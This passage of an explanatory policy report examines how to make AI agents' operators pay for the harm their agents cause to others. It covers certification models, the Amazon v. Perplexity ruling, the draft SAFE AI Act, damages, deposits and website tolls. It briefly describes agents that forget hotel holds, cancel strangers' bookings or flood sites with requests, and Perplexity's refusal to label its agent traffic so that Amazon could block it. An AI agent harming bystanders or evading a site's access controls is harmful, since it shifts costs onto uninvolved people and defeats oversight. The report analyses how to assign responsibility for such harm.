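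They also see a use for taxes whose rates don't match the harm. An authority unsure of the right rate can accept one that is too low and spend the revenue on inspectors and audits. In the United States, for example, fees from tobacco companies help pay for tobacco regulation. Better oversight could also produce the measurements needed to set a more accurate tax.

### Requiring safety in return for access

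An agent's provider can prevent some harm through better design, and a fee per request gives it little reason to do so. Zhang and Xu include this kind of prevention in their model of delegation rights. The cost of security failures, privacy leaks and excess load falls as the provider invests in mitigation:

*security cost = starting risk ÷ (1 + effectiveness × investment)*

With their illustrative values of 0.15 for the starting risk and 2 for effectiveness, one unit of investment cuts the cost from 0.15 to 0.05, and a second unit cuts it only to 0.03.

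In the model, the user, the provider and the platform bargain over the value that remains after the security cost and split it according to the Shapley value. The provider receives a third of any reduction in that cost, whether the platform or the user controls access. If the provider could prevent $2 of harm by spending $1 on safety alone, it would recover only 67 cents, so it would not spend the money.

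Zhang and Xu propose making access depend on safety. A platform may refuse an agent if the provider's estimated risk is above a published limit, but once the provider brings the risk below that limit, the platform can't refuse the agent merely for being automated. Requirements for access could include the user's explicit permission, a way to withdraw it, records of what the agent did and compliance with limits on the number of requests.

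The limit must not be too loose or too strict. With the values above, a limit of 0.05 requires one unit of investment and a limit of 0.03 requires two. A provider will stay uncertified if meeting the standard costs more than protected access is worth. In the paper's main simulation, the best limit requires more investment than the provider would choose to make, so Zhang and Xu suggest that subsidies or deposits might also be necessary.

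The simulated gains from certification are unreliable because they don't follow from the model's equations. In the best possible case, the paper reports output of 12.39 and total welfare of 10.90, but subtracting investment and security costs from that output leaves about 6.5. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on these figures.

The model may also overstate the provider's incentive to prevent harm to others. It subtracts the whole security cost from the value that the three parties share, so the provider always bears part of it. Harm to a bystander would not reduce that shared value, and the provider would gain nothing by preventing it. The security cost in the model also does not rise with the number of requests. The part of a certificate that would help the booking site is an enforceable limit of 50 requests.

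### Who accesses a website when an agent does?

Liability requires a court to decide whose act caused the harm. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered this question in *Amazon v. Perplexity* in August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, applies to AI agents.

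Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots of the page in the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for what to do next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome, and Perplexity declined to label their traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a lower court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site.

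The appeals court lifted that order. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They held that the user accesses Amazon and the assistant is a tool for doing so. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its claim that Perplexity had broken this law or a similar Californian one. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

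The ruling is narrow. It concerns a preliminary order, and the case has gone back to the lower court. Ropes & Gray notes that the result might differ for an agent that contacts a website directly from its operator's servers. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable under tort law, which covers wrongful harm outside contracts, and said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In an earlier dispute over automated copying of LinkedIn profiles, the company hiQ largely won on the anti-hacking law but later accepted a $500,000 judgment for breach of contract.

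If the user is the one who accesses the site, the user may also bear the legal risk. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) makes this point in its headline, and the judges worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's customers. He also expects courts to look more closely at how much a provider helps its users, and to treat the provider as the responsible party if it helps too much.

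The anti-hacking claim depended on who accessed Amazon's computers, so the ruling doesn't help estimate the size of any external cost. Amazon could sue a customer for breaking its terms, but a contract claim wouldn't help another shopper who waited longer for a page to load, because that shopper has no contract with the customer.

### The draft SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, would instead make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). As of 4 December it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

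What the rule covers would depend mainly on the word "unintended". It might well cover an agent that cancels a stranger's gym booking. But the booking agent's 100 requests are intended, so the delay they cause could fall outside the rule.

### When damages work better than a fee

Damages depend on what happened, so they can reward precautions that a flat fee does not. In the earlier example of forgotten hotel holds, an agent failed on 1 trip in 100, and each failure cost other people $200, or $40 with an alarm. If the alarm costs the operator 50 cents a trip, it is worth having, because it prevents an average of $1.60 of harm a trip.

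| What the operator faces (invented figures) | Expected payment without alarm | Expected payment with alarm | Saving from the alarm | Does it buy the alarm? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Full damages after every failure | $2.00 | $0.40 | $1.60 | **Yes** |
| A flat fee of $2 a trip | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0 | No |
| Damages, but victims trace 1 failure in 4 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.40 | No |
| Damages, but the operator has only $50 | $0.50 | $0.40 | $0.10 | No |

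The operator pays the same flat fee, equal to the average harm, with or without the alarm. An authority could offer a discount for alarms, but it would have to know about them and every other precaution that works. A court needs to know only what the failure cost, and the operator can look for the cheapest way to prevent it.

When victims can trace only a quarter of failures, the operator expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm. A court that knew this fraction could correct for it by awarding four times the loss in each traced case. That remedy does not work against an operator or principal who lacks the money to pay.

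An agent could instead put down a deposit before it starts. Tomašev and colleagues propose this for tasks with serious consequences. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to an insurance pool or to the injured party. A $200 deposit would restore the full incentive to buy the alarm. Someone who can't afford that much could buy insurance, and the insurer would have a reason to charge less for an agent with an alarm.

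Small losses spread over many people are harder to recover through lawsuits. If agents send a busy site 100,000 requests a day and each causes 0.9 cents' worth of delay to other users, those users lose $900 a day, or about $330,000 a year. If people make 900,000 requests a day, the loss is a tenth of a cent per request. Nobody would sue over so little, and few would know they had lost anything. Some legal systems let people combine their claims, but finding the victims and proving each person's delay could cost more than the award. A fee collected with each agent request avoids the need to do either.

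Under a negligence rule, the injured person has to show that somebody was careless, and sending 100 requests that a website accepts may not be careless. Strict liability makes whoever caused the harm pay for it even if they were careful. This could lead the agent to make fewer requests, but only if the people it delayed claimed compensation.

Liability for design faults works better when it falls on the provider than on the principal, because a traveller can't install an alarm in someone else's software. Making travellers liable for forgotten holds would give them reason to pay up to $1.60 more per trip for an agent with an alarm, but few would know enough about the risk to ask for one. This reasoning doesn't apply to harmful instructions, because the easiest precaution is for the principal not to give them.

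### Tolls, blocks and the open web

Many people object that measures against agents also close the web to people. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the Ninth Circuit's view that banning Perplexity's shopping assistant "would impair consumer choice". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), joined by the browser maker Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI. In the EFF's *Appeals Court Agrees with EFF*, Crocker (2026) welcomed the ruling as a common-sense reading of the law. News publishers supported Amazon through a brief filed by the News/Media Alliance (2026).

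Goldman worries that if every site can use contracts to turn its preferences into legal obligations, people may have to check whether they are allowed to visit each one, and may break the rules without knowing it. He accepts that sites need to be able to keep out hostile visitors, but expects them to claim more power than they need.

Technical barriers can affect people directly. The imperfect detector described earlier flagged 45,000 human requests a day on a site that received a million in total. If the site demanded payment for each flagged request, people without a digital wallet could not continue, and a blind visitor whose screen reader resembled a bot might be asked to pay on every page.

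Default settings could spread such barriers widely. Cloudflare says site owners will have tools to decide who gets in, but many owners may never change the defaults. Limy's *AI search just got a price tag* reports that, from 15 September 2026, new sites and those on Cloudflare's free plan would by default block agent crawlers on pages that carry adverts. A reader who relies on an agent could then lose access to a page whose owner never chose to exclude agents.

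Supporters of paid access reply that the open web was never free to run. Lohe and colleagues argue that sites used to fund their content by selling human attention to advertisers, and that agents don't look at adverts. If sites can't charge agents, some may require everyone to log in, which could leave their pages less open than a one-cent charge that needs no account. A planned feature of the Gateway would let a site offer a price to visitors it would otherwise turn away for not logging in.

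A free allowance would protect most people from the toll. Suppose the reservation site gives every visitor 50 free requests and charges 1.2 cents for each one after. A person who makes ten requests by hand pays nothing. The agent stops at 50, because the next 50 would bring a net gain of only 10 cents before the 60-cent toll. The traveller keeps the 70-cent gain from the free requests, although the site and its users still bear 60 cents of cost. The site would have to stop travellers from collecting more than one allowance, and anonymous tokens are one way to do that without asking for names.

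An allowance doesn't stop a powerful site from overcharging for use above the limit. Zhang and Xu point out that the same restriction on agents can protect a platform's systems or shield its business from competition. A published estimate of the cost would help outsiders tell which purpose a restriction serves. The reservation site could use its server bills and measured delays to justify a charge of 1.2 cents, but not 4 cents.
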